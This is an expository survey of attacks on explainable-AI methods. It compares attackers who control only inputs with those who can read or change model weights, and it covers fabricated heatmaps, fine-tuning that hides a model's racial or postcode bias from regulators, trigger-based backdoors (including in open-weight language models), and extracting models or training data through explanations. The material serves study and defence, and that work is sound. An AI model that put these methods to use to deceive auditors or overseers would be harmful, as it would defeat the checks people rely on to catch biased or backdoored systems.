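# Threat models for explainable AI: attackers who control model weights and attackers who control only inputs

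## What explanation methods do and what a threat model states

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. A deep neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers mean little to a human reader. Explanation methods report which parts of the input, or which internal concepts, drove the output. Attackers can falsify these explanations. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews more than 50 papers on such attacks and defenses. In many of the attacks it describes, the explanation changes while the output stays the same.

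What an attacker can falsify depends on what the attacker controls. Suppose a lender screens loan applications with a credit model bought from a supplier, who trained it on past loans. Applicants enter their income, debts and address on a form, and the model predicts whether they are likely to repay or default. A regulator concerned about discrimination reads explanations of the decisions. An applicant controls only the form, whereas the supplier had full control of the model before the lender used it.

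The credit model is a classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines classification as predicting which of several discrete categories an input falls into. A classifier's behavior depends on its architecture, which is the layout of the computation, and its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Given an input, the model computes a score for every category and predicts the category with the highest score. The weights stay fixed after training, so the prediction for a given applicant then changes only if somebody changes the input or the model.

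### Explanation methods

A few kinds of model, such as short decision trees, need no separate explanation because anyone can follow them from the top to the answer. For the rest, researchers mostly use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's output that a separate method computes after training. This separation lets engineers improve the explanation method without changing the model. But Noppel and Wressnegger point out in *SoK*, a systematisation of attacks on explanations, that the explanation can diverge from the computation that produced the prediction, and that an adversary can exploit the difference.

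Explanation methods most commonly produce an attribution map, which gives each input feature a relevance score for one prediction. For a loan application, the map is a short list of scores, such as +0.4 for income and −0.7 for a missed payment. For an image, the features are pixels, and software displays the scores as a heatmap. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue slides, scales the scores from −1 to 1 and colours pixels red if they favour the class in question and blue if they count against it.

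Five explanation methods recur in the research on attacks. One of them, the plain gradient method, measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel.

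*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass earlier, usually at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds a stack of feature maps, each a small grid recording where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, then adds up the weighted grids and discards the negative values. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for some of the networks in the paper.

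Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, continuing layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) requires the total to stay the same at every layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. In its basic rule, a neuron's share is proportional to its activation times the connection weight, which is the amount it fed forward during the prediction.

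*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which explains a model's output using only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

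SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players. A feature's score is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, the score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. If a credit model adds 0.02 points for each thousand pounds of income, and an applicant earns £70,000 against an average of £50,000, income scores +0.4. For other models, the exact calculation sums over every subset of features, about a million for 20 features, so in practice software approximates it.

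These methods differ in the access they need. Noppel and Wressnegger call an explanation method white-box if it reads the model's parameters and black-box if it sees only inputs and outputs. The gradient method, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation are white-box methods because they run backwards through the network and so need its weights. LIME is a black-box method that only queries the model. SHAP has versions of both kinds. Kernel SHAP estimates the scores from queries, while Linear SHAP and Deep SHAP use the model's weights or internal structure. The regulator could run LIME or Kernel SHAP with only permission to submit test applications, though both submit artificial inputs that a dishonest operator may learn to recognise. The regulator would need the weights to run Grad-CAM on an image model.

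Explanations of the same prediction can disagree even without an attack. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. They apply integrated gradients, a relative of the gradient method that adds up gradients along a line from a reference input to the real one. If both features are 0 in the reference input, each gets half the credit. If the reference instead has the first feature at 1 and the second at 0, the second gets all the credit. Both results are correct because each compares the input with a different reference. The same survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A strange-looking map is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and this ambiguity helps attackers.

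### Why a false explanation matters

Faithful explanations can reveal faults that accuracy figures miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of unseen examples correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism class.

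A doctor uses explanations in much the same way for individual patients. In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor compares that list with what she knows of medicine and the patient, then decides whether to accept the prediction. If somebody has falsified the list, her check no longer works, and she may be more confident in a wrong diagnosis than she would have been without an explanation.

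Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people answers from an AI system together with written explanations. Some answers were wrong and came with explanations framed to persuade. Participants trusted these almost as much as correct answers with ordinary explanations, by their own report, and fact-driven subjects such as medicine were among the most vulnerable. The study measured trust in prose from a language model, so it is only indirect evidence about heatmaps. Still, most participants based their trust on the explanation rather than the underlying facts, and a doctor short of time could easily do the same with a heatmap.

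Security analysts hope that explanations will expose attacks on the model. One such attack is the adversarial example, an input deliberately modified to make a deployed model produce a wrong output. Researchers usually require the modification to be small, for instance by capping how much any pixel can change, but the right limit depends on the setting. A malware author, for example, can change a program in any way that leaves it able to do its damage.

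A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a white square that makes an image classifier return whatever label the attacker picked. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or routine testing would set it off. The supplier of the credit model might have built it to approve any application for exactly 7,313 pounds.

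An accurate heatmap could reveal the white square by highlighting it. Noppel and Wressnegger report that hopes of detecting attacks this way were widespread, but that current explanation methods do not justify them, because an attacker can manipulate the explanation along with the prediction. The risk extends beyond image models. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text together, reports that Kuppa and Le-Khac attacked LIME and SHAP in cybersecurity settings in 2020.

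A doctor and the hospital that runs her software generally want the same thing, but a regulator reads explanations that may come from the company under investigation. Baniecki and Biecek list regulatory audit among the uses of explanation methods, and they mention that manipulation would do real harm in systems that help judges decide on bail. If the credit model penalises certain postcodes but the attribution map puts the weight on income, the regulator may close the case, and rejected applicants lose the one outside party who might have noticed the penalty.

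### Threat models

Whether any of these people can rely on an explanation depends on the attacker they have in mind. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and when, what limits them, and what they want. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) groups most of this under goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without a threat model, nobody can test a claim of security. An attacker with no stated limits may flip bits in the weights or change the entire image, and hardly any defence survives that. If the designers instead claim robustness to input changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance, an attack within that distance refutes the claim. Other attacks may be well worth knowing about, but they don't refute it.

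The same discipline applies to explanations. Even if a heatmap holds steady under small changes to the pixels, a supplier who retrained the network could still have manipulated it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, since the same percentage can measure quite different risks.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) is a useful example of a threat model stated in full. Its attacker can read and write the complete weight file of a published language model. According to the paper, this could be a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, or someone who intercepts the file between a download site and the user. The attacker also has a small collection of reference text and, for one of the attacks, a chosen string for the model to produce. The attacker's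 power is limited, because whether a planted output causes any harm depends on what the receiving system authorises the model to do.

In a threat model, "white box" and "black box" describe what the attacker knows, not how the explanation method works. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters and uses that knowledge to design an attack, while a black-box attacker lacks it and may only be able to submit queries. A white-box explanation method reads the parameters to produce an explanation. Either kind of attacker can target either kind of explanation method. For example, someone who has downloaded a public model can study its weights and then attack LIME, a black-box explanation method. Conversely, *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack on post-hoc explanations of image classifiers that needs no access to the model's architecture or weights.

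Neither sense of the term implies that anyone can change the weights. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the model under an attacker's capabilities and familiarity with the model under a separate category, knowledge. Carlini and colleagues say that designers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

In the lender's case, a threat model would describe the applicant as someone who wants the loan and can alter the entries on her own form when she applies, but only as far as her payslips and bank statements support the changes. She may know every weight if the supplier has published the model, but she cannot change any of them. The supplier could set all the weights before delivery, subject to the lender's acceptance tests, and might want to hide the model's reliance on postcodes. The lender may also be dishonest, and it decides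 which explanations reach the regulator.

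## Two attackers compared: what each can read, change and gain

The applicant, the supplier and the lender differ most in what they can change, which is how Noppel and Wressnegger classify attacks. In input manipulation, the attacker alters the input to a fixed model, as the applicant does when she edits her form. In model manipulation, the attacker alters the model, as the supplier can before delivery. In system manipulation, the attacker may alter any part of the service, including the software that computes and delivers explanations. The lender can do this because it runs the service.

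System manipulation gives an attacker the most freedom. A dishonest lender could decide applications with a biased model and also train several unbiased models. For each refusal, it would show the regulator an explanation from whichever unbiased model came closest to the same answer. Some attackers control only part of the system. Fan and colleagues describe a financial assistant in which an attacker hijacks the software between the model and the web page. This attacker can rewrite an explanation's text but cannot change the model's outputs.

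Most published attacks assume much less power than this. Of the 31 entries in Noppel and Wressnegger's table, 16 change only the input, six only the model, five both, and four the system.

### Read access and write access

An attacker with "access to the model" may be able to read its weights, change them, or both. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) describes several attacks that all assume the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. The attacker changes the image in some of these attacks and the weights in another.

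Vassilev and colleagues note in the NIST taxonomy that attackers who cannot modify a model's parameters may still need to see them to mount stronger attacks. Suppose a hospital uses a published image model. An attacker who controls only inputs can download the same model, work out on a private copy how each pixel affects the heatmap, and submit a doctored scan without changing the hospital's copy.

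| | Cannot read the original weights | Can read the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Can change only inputs** | Submits altered inputs and studies the answers | Calculates on a private copy how to alter an input |
| **Can change the weights** | Swaps in a different model, or corrupts the training data | Adjusts the original weights until the explanations change |

An intruder can change a model's weights without reading them by overwriting the model file. Someone who slips bad examples into the training data also changes the weights, though indirectly. Noppel and Wressnegger consider it an open question how much such poisoning matters for explanations, because altering the explanations of even a few inputs this way takes substantial resources.

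Attackers without the weights also differ in whether they can see explanations. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, review 25 studies of attackers who use explanations to copy models or recover private data. They argue that the labels "black-box" and "white-box" obscure how the attacker gets the explanation. For example, the service may release it or the attacker may compute it. Access to explanations also matters when the attacker wants to falsify them. The attack in *eXIAA* needs the model's predictions and explanations but not its weights, so it would be much harder to use against a lender that showed explanations only to its regulator.

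### The input-only attacker's problem

An attacker's task can be written as an optimisation problem, with a goal to pursue and limits to respect. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one. F(x) is the class that the model predicts, h(x) is the explanation, and r is the explanation the attacker would like to see. An input-only attacker who wants to change the explanation and keep the prediction has this problem:

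minimise d(h(x′), r) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and F(x′) = F(x)

Here d measures how far apart two explanations are, and ε is the largest change the attacker can make to the input. The attacker looks for a nearby input that gets the same prediction and an explanation as close as possible to r.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, solve a version of this problem with read access to the weights. They minimise ‖h(x′) − r‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖², where g(x) is the model's full list of class scores and γ sets how much the scores matter. The condition on the prediction is now a penalty on changes to every class score, not only the winning one. The formula has no term for the size of the change to the image, so they checked afterwards that the altered images still looked like the originals. In one example, an altered picture of a dog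 received the heatmap of a cat. In tests on 100 images for each explanation method, the predicted class never changed, and the median shift in the output was around 0.001.

The size limit ε suits photographs, where the attacker wants nobody to notice the change. In other settings, the attacker often controls only some of the features. Researchers express this limit as a mask, a list marking each feature as changeable or fixed. The applicant can edit her stated income but not a credit history that the lender fetches itself. On an image, the mask might mark only a small patch as changeable. A patch strong enough to change the prediction will normally show high relevance in the heatmap and reveal the attack, so the attacker also has to penalise relevance on the patch.

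A further limit is universality, which requires one change to work on every input, such as the same constant added to every image or the same patch pasted onto each. This is harder than tailoring a change to one image.

### The weight-controlling attacker's problem

Now the inputs stay as they are and the weights θ become θ′:

minimise the average of d(h(x, θ′), r(x)) over many inputs x, subject to θ′ passing the buyer's tests

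The attacker may want a different explanation r(x) for each input. In this basic form, the attacker can change the weights by any amount. An attacker with full control of the model can even build a new one with a different architecture. Noppel and Wressnegger mention tighter limits from research on attacks against predictions, such as flipping only a few bits or hiding an effect that appears only after the model is compressed. They expect similar limits to apply to attacks on explanations.

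Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tune existing image networks by continuing their training with a new objective. This objective adds the ordinary classification loss to λ times a penalty for explanations that differ from the ones they want. The classification loss keeps the model useful, and λ sets how much accuracy they will give up to make the explanations more deceptive.

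The buyer's tests can take two forms. One checks accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right. Noppel and Wressnegger call a manipulated model **ε-accurate** if its accuracy is at most ε below that of an honestly trained reference model:

acc(θ) − acc(θ′) ≤ ε

The other test compares the two models' answers. The agreement rate, also called fidelity, is the share of inputs on which both models predict the same class, whether or not that class is correct. Two models are **ε-agreeing** if they disagree on at most a share ε of inputs:

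1 − agreement rate ≤ ε

Suppose the lender tests the credit model on 1,000 past loans and tolerates ε = 0.02. An honest model gets 100 wrong and the supplier's manipulated model gets 110 wrong, so the manipulated model's accuracy is one percentage point lower and it passes the accuracy test. If its 110 errors include the honest model's 100, the two models disagree on only 10 loans. They then agree on 99% of the loans, and the manipulated model also passes the agreement test.

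But the 110 errors might fall on entirely different loans. With only two possible answers, the models disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong, so they now disagree on 100 + 110 = 210 loans. The agreement rate drops to 79% and the manipulated model fails, although its accuracy is the same as before. On any one set of cases, agreement is the stricter requirement, because accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of cases on which the models disagree.

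Agreement is also harder to check than accuracy. An accuracy test needs past loans with known outcomes, whereas an agreement test needs the honest model or a record of its answers. A lender buying its first credit model has neither. But if an intruder replaces a model already in use, the lender can compare new answers with old ones.

The result of an agreement test also depends on the inputs used. Noppel and Wressnegger define ε-agreement over the complete feature space, which includes applications no real person would submit, but a practical test uses a sample of realistic ones. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes models that reproduce arbitrary target explanations while keeping every class probability the same on the data, so an agreement test on real applications would not detect them.

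An attacker who controls the system, such as a lender, can keep using the original model for decisions and take the explanations from somewhere else. The decisions then match the original model's perfectly.

### What the attack changes

Attackers also choose which outputs to change. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three kinds of attack that take the explanation into account.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | Example |
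|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction-preserving** | Stays the same | Changes | A credit model still penalises certain postcodes, but the attribution map gives them no weight |
| **Explanation-preserving** | Changes | Stays the same | A model reads a stop sign as a speed limit, and the heatmap still covers the sign |
| **Dual** | Changes | Changes | A malware scanner passes a malicious app, and the explanation points to harmless features |

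An ordinary adversarial example changes the prediction without controlling the explanation, so it belongs to none of the three. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that forces a chosen prediction on data such as heart recordings while keeping the explanation close to the original. Despite the name "dual-target", this attack is explanation-preserving in the terminology used here.

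An attacker sometimes needs to change the explanation as well as the prediction. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that a malware author gains nothing if the scanner passes a program but the explanation still lists its malicious features. The attacker needs a dual attack, which also makes the explanation highlight harmless features. A loan applicant has the same problem. If the model approves her but the explanation still scores a missed payment at −0.7, a clerk may well look again. Leaving the explanation unchanged is less risky with a road sign, because a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction but not what the model detected there.

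An attacker who changes an explanation may or may not have a particular replacement in mind. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to reproduce one fixed map, such as the cat's heatmap. Some maps may be impossible to produce. For example, under layer-wise relevance propagation the scores must add up to the output, so a non-zero output can't have an all-zero map.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker only tries to move the explanation as far as possible from the original. One way is to lower the scores of the pixels that originally mattered most, regardless of which pixels replace them.

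A semi-targeted attack applies a rule to each honest explanation, such as inverting the map, swapping the explanations of two classes, or suppressing only one region. A supplier hiding a postcode penalty would probably choose the last rule, because giving every applicant the same explanation would soon arouse suspicion. For a single input, a semi-targeted attack is the same as a targeted one, because the rule yields one map.

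### Who wants which attack

An outsider usually wants to get one favorable decision without being noticed. The applicant wants her own loan approved, and a malware author wants one program to pass the scanner. Both need a different prediction, so they are likely to choose an explanation-preserving or dual attack if anyone will read the explanation.

A supplier or owner more often wants a whole model to look acceptable. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer who discovers that an income-prediction model is biased and hides the bias instead of removing it. A regulator can check the model's accuracy on held-out data but relies on explanations to check its fairness. In the paper's demonstration on census records, the original network's explanations gave high importance to race and sex. After fine-tuning, they no longer did, and accuracy was essentially the same. This is a prediction-preserving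 attack because the developer is content with the model's decisions.

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes input attacks that change the explanation but leave the prediction alone. A loan refusal might be correct but come with the wrong reasons, so that the applicant spends a year fixing something that didn't affect the decision. An attacker could also make a refusal appear to rest on race or religion, which would discredit a fair model. A competitor of the lender might want that, and could do it without changing the weights.

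Vadillo and colleagues also consider a doctor who has made a wrong diagnosis while the model has the right one. An attacker who alters the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor removes the warning that its disagreement would have given her. Almost any explanation may satisfy a novice, but an expert will spot a plainly wrong one. Vadillo and colleagues argue that to fool an expert, the attacker needs real ambiguity, such as an image with two objects in it and a heatmap on the less important one.

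Conversely, someone who controls the weights may care about individual decisions. A supplier could sell approvals by building in a backdoor and telling paying customers to ask for exactly 7,313 pounds. The customer only has to enter this trigger and needs no access to the weights. Noppel and colleagues built image classifiers with backdoors for all three goals. In one version the trigger changes only the explanation, in another it changes both the explanation and the prediction, and in the third it changes the prediction but leaves the original explanation in place.

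### Timing, reach, cost and traces

The input-only attacker acts after the model is in service, each time a decision matters to them. The weight-controlling attacker normally acts earlier, during training or before delivery. Tests at delivery can therefore catch a manipulated model, but not a manipulated input that hasn't been submitted yet. They also miss a model that an intruder swaps in after delivery.

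The attacks differ more in how many explanations they can falsify. Dombrowski and colleagues compute a separate change for each image, whereas Heo and colleagues change the model once and falsify explanations even for images they didn't use in the attack. They tested this on 10,000 validation images. When they fine-tuned a network called VGG19 to push Grad-CAM's heatmaps towards the edge of the picture, the attack met their criterion for success on 89% of the images.

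A weight attack does not automatically deceive every explanation method. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, a VGG19 network that fooled Grad-CAM on 89% of images fooled a version of layer-wise relevance propagation on only 6%. When they fine-tuned against layer-wise relevance propagation instead, other methods were often affected as well. These results are more mixed than *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* suggests when it reports that the attacks generalise to all the methods considered. A regulator who applies a method the supplier didn't anticipate has some chance of avoiding the deception, but shouldn't count on it.

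A backdoor affects more than one input but not all of them. Noppel and colleagues' model gives false explanations for any image that carries the trigger, which in one experiment was a square covering 1.6% of the picture. Without the trigger, the model behaves almost normally.

The computation required follows the same pattern. The attack by Dombrowski and colleagues takes a few thousand optimisation steps for each image. *eXIAA* describes an attack that takes a single step, but it must still be repeated for each image. Fine-tuning needs training data and a good deal of computation at the start, up to 100 passes through the data in the experiments of Noppel and colleagues. After that, each further false explanation needs no more optimisation. The input attack clearly takes less work for one loan, provided the attacker can make the change at all, but it is impractical for every customer of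 a bank.

An input attack leaves evidence in the input. The lender's records contain the doctored form, which an investigator can compare with payslips or an original scan. The model file is unchanged, so checking it won't reveal the attack. A weight attack changes the model but leaves the inputs ordinary, and only someone who can compare the model with an unaltered copy can see the change. If the supplier manipulated the model before anyone else saw it, there may be no unaltered copy outside the supplier's offices.

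Accuracy is a weak clue that a model has been manipulated. Heo and colleagues' manipulated networks lost around two percentage points on the strictest measure, and at worst, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.0%. A buyer who never saw the original figure would have no reason to find 73% suspicious. Noppel and colleagues' backdoored models scored between about 91% and 92% on images without the trigger, compared with 91.9% for the original. In one version, accuracy on images with the trigger fell to 82%, but the buyer would already have to know the trigger to measure that drop.

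Adding random noise can expose some doctored inputs, because a carefully tuned change may stop working when the input shifts slightly. Heo and colleagues tried a similar test on one of their manipulated networks by adding noise to its weights. The network's accuracy fell much as the original's did, and its false explanations largely remained.

### A second classification

Baniecki and Biecek also sort attacks by what changes, but their categories are the data, the model, both, and the explanation. Within these they define ten common types. The two classifications match in the simplest cases. For example, Baniecki and Biecek classify altering one image as an attack on data, while Noppel and Wressnegger call it input manipulation.

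Slack and colleagues attack LIME and SHAP with a detector that recognises the artificial inputs these methods submit and sends them to a harmless-looking model instead of the one that handles real inputs. Baniecki and Biecek classify this as a change to the model, while Noppel and Wressnegger classify it as system manipulation. The choice affects who a defender should worry about. If the detector and both models can be supplied as one package, the supplier could carry out the attack without ever running the service. Classifying it as system manipulation suggests that the operator is the threat instead.

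The ten types also cover goals unevenly. Baniecki and Biecek's formula for an adversarial example against explanations requires the prediction to stay the same, so the attack on heart recordings doesn't fit it, but their backdoor formulas include all three goals. Noppel and Wressnegger avoid this problem by treating what the attacker can change and what the attacker wants separately.

Baniecki and Biecek's scheme is broader on data, though. Some explanation methods need a reference dataset as well as the input and the model, and an attacker may be able to change that dataset alone. In the earlier SHAP example, an applicant's income of £70,000 scored +0.4 because the average was £50,000. If an attacker replaces the reference dataset with one that averages £70,000, the score becomes 0.02 × (70 − 70) = 0. The applicant's form and the model's weights have not changed, but the explanation now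 attributes nothing to income. Noppel and Wressnegger have no separate category for this attack. Their closest is system manipulation, even if the attacker controls only the data on past applicants.

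## Which deployments let a party change inputs, read weights or alter them

The lender could send each application to a company that hosts a credit model, download a free model and run it in-house, or pay a contractor to train one. Each arrangement lets different people change inputs, read weights or alter them, so an attack that is easy under one may be impossible under another.

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities of attackers on predictive models, which include classifiers. The attacker may control the model's parameters, its inputs after deployment, the source code of the learning software, or part of the training data. The attacker may also be able to submit inputs and receive predictions (query access). The last entry, "label limit", is a restriction that applies to attackers who can plant training examples but cannot choose their labels.

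The taxonomy lists four attacker capabilities for generative models, which produce text or images. Three involve training data, parameters and queries, as before. The new one, resource control, is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. A loan applicant would have this ability if a language model summarised her supporting letters for the loan officer.

Neither list includes explanations. Under the taxonomy's definition, query access to a predictive model returns only labels or confidence scores. The table below adds a column for who sees explanations and uses "operator" for whoever runs the model. The table omits source code, which matters in every setting. Someone who tampers with a popular explanation library can falsify explanations without changing any inputs or weights.

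| Setting | Who chooses inputs | Who can read the weights | Who can change the weights | Who influences the training data | Who sees explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed prediction service** | Customers | Operator | Operator | Operator, and people whose records it collects | Operator, if anyone |
| **Service that returns explanations** | Customers | Operator | Operator | Operator, and people whose records it collects | Operator and customers |
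| **Open-weight model run by its user** | User and the user's customers | Anyone | Publisher before release, then the user on their own copy | Publisher, and authors of the web pages it collects | Anyone, by computing them |
| **Model or adapter from a public hub** | User and the user's customers | Anyone | Uploader, or whoever hijacks the account or the download | Uploader, and the uploader's data sources | Anyone, by computing them |
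| **Outsourced training** | Client and its customers | Contractor, then also the client | Contractor until delivery, then the client | Client and contractor | Client and contractor |
| **Customer fine-tuning service** | Customer | Provider | Provider directly, customer only through data | Customer, for the fine-tuning stage | Provider, and the customer if the service returns them |
| **Insider or intruder** | Anyone with an account | Anyone with read permission for the model file | Anyone with write permission for the model file | Anyone who can edit the training records | Anyone who can open the stored explanations |
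| **Model submitted to a regulator** | Regulator, during its own tests | Company, and the regulator if it receives the file | Company, before submission | Company | Company and regulator |

### Hosted models

A lender that uses a closed prediction service sends it an application and gets back a decision. The applicant fills in the form and the lender submits it, so either could doctor the input. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that a threat model separately identify the person who sends the query, the person whose data it contains, and the attacker. For a loan application, these might be a clerk, an applicant, and a competitor who has broken into the clerk's email.

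The weights stay hidden only as long as the operator's staff and security protect them. An employee with read permission for the model file can leak it, and any applicant who obtains a copy can then study it. An employee with write permission can replace the model. Companies often give these permissions to different people, which is a practical reason to treat them separately in a threat model.

A regulator may receive the model file or only a connection to the running service. If it has the file, it can read the weights and compute its own explanations, although the company chose those weights. If it has only a connection, it also has to trust that the company runs the same model on test applications as on real ones.

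### Models that change hands

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can read them. A user who runs the model can also alter their own copy, which matters if the user is a lender that wants to hide how it makes decisions. The lender's customers can test inputs on an identical copy before they apply, unless the lender has privately fine-tuned the model. In that case, they have only the original weights.

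The table lists an open-weight model separately from a stranger's upload to a public hub because the possible attackers differ. Anyone can upload a modified copy of a well-known model. Many uploads are adapters, small files of weight changes that the user adds to a base model. A trustworthy base model doesn't protect the user from a malicious adapter, because the adapter changes how the model behaves.

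*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* does not assume that the attacker has the victim's private training data or knows which prompts the victim will use. Some of its experiments ran on consumer hardware, so an attacker wouldn't need expensive equipment. The paper presents hijacked accounts and intercepted downloads as possibilities, not as recorded incidents.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking downloaded training data against a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. The same check works for model files. It detects changes made by an interceptor, because an altered file has a different hash, but not changes made by a malicious maintainer, who can publish the altered file's hash.

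Users often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, but the NIST taxonomy cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by the user and additional safety training. Scanning the file for ordinary software vulnerabilities doesn't rule out manipulated weights. Vassilev and colleagues write that detecting them will require new methods, and they advise designers to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its outputs can do.

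A contractor hired to train a model has even more freedom than an uploader, because the contractor also writes or chooses the training code. Vassilev and colleagues mention control of that code as a way to plant a backdoor without tampering with the client's data. The client has some advantages over someone who downloads a stranger's model, because it knows whom it hired and can hold back some of its past loans for testing.

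### What explanations teach an attacker

Customers can learn a good deal about a model from its answers, so hiding the weights protects a service less than the table might suggest. In the linear credit model from the earlier SHAP example, where the features are independent of one another, an applicant with an income of £70,000 gets a score of +0.4 for income, and her friend with £60,000 gets +0.2. The extra £10,000 adds 0.2, so the weight is 0.02 per thousand pounds. The applicant's score of +0.4 then means her income is £20,000 above the average, so the average is £50,000. If the two friends differ on every feature, they can repeat the calculation for each one and work out all the model's weights without seeing the model file.

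Plain gradients make this even easier. For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient with respect to the input is w, so a single explanation reveals every weight except the constant b. Oksuz and colleagues report a result by Milli and colleagues for networks with d input features and one hidden layer of h units. An attacker who sees only labels needs at least on the order of d × h queries to recover the model, while, under certain assumptions about the weights, one who sees gradients needs on the order of h log h. For 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, ignoring constant factors, that is 78,400 queries with labels and several hundred with gradients.

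The same researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Their copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, whereas a copy made with label queries needed 1,000. Larger models take more queries to copy. In a study by Miura and colleagues on small colour photographs, gradient explanations cut the number of queries needed for a copy with 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million. A service would probably notice 2.5 million queries from one customer.

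A counterfactual explanation shows roughly where approval ends and refusal begins by giving a nearby input that would have received another decision, such as the same application with £3,000 more income. Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries for counterfactuals on census data to build a copy that agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. LIME and SHAP explanations helped attackers choose which query to send next, and 100 queries were enough to copy a simple model of breast cancer data closely. The attack failed on images because the two methods' pixel-level scores were not informative enough.

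Switching off the explanations only partly solves the problem, because a customer can still run LIME without the operator's help, or train a copy of the model on the service's predictions and explain the copy. Oksuz and colleagues list other sources of explanations that the query interface doesn't control: a report written for somebody else and later leaked, privileged access during training or debugging, and a simplified public version of the whole model.

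A leaked report can reveal private information about the person it describes. In the SHAP example, anyone who knows the weight and the average can recover the income of £70,000 from the score of +0.4. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi showed that this reconstruction is exact for linear regression when the Shapley values are exact.

Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, studied services that hide weights and gradients but return a label and an explanation. Their attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker uses LIME's linear model as an approximate boundary between two decisions and calculates the record's distance from it. This works because training records tend to lie at a different distance from the boundary than other records do. The attacker first calibrates a threshold on as few as about 30 records whose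 status is already known, then needs one query per target.

Hamdache and colleagues report success rates of up to 0.95, though that result is not typical, and an outsider may struggle to find 30 records with known membership status. Still, a service that relied on an earlier study by Shokri and colleagues, which found no useful membership signal in LIME explanations, would have underestimated how much its explanations revealed.

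These studies are about copying models and exposing data, and Oksuz and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that only manipulate explanations. Copying a model may help an attacker manipulate the original's explanations, but this isn't guaranteed. An attacker who recovers the exact weights has the same access as one who downloaded the model. A copy that only makes the same predictions may have quite different gradients, so an image altered to change the copy's heatmap may not change the original's. Vassilev and colleagues report that some attacks designed on open-weight language models also work on closed ones. It is safest to assume that customers of a service that returns raw gradients can learn the weights. That assumption would usually be too pessimistic for a service that returns a short written reason.

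### Influence through training data

A person who controls some of the training data falls between the two attackers. Like an attacker who controls the weights, she changes the weights, and the change can affect other people's applications for as long as the model is in use. But she can change them only through the records she controls, much as an input-only attacker can act only through the records she submits. She cannot set any particular weight or choose the training procedure, and she may never see the finished model.

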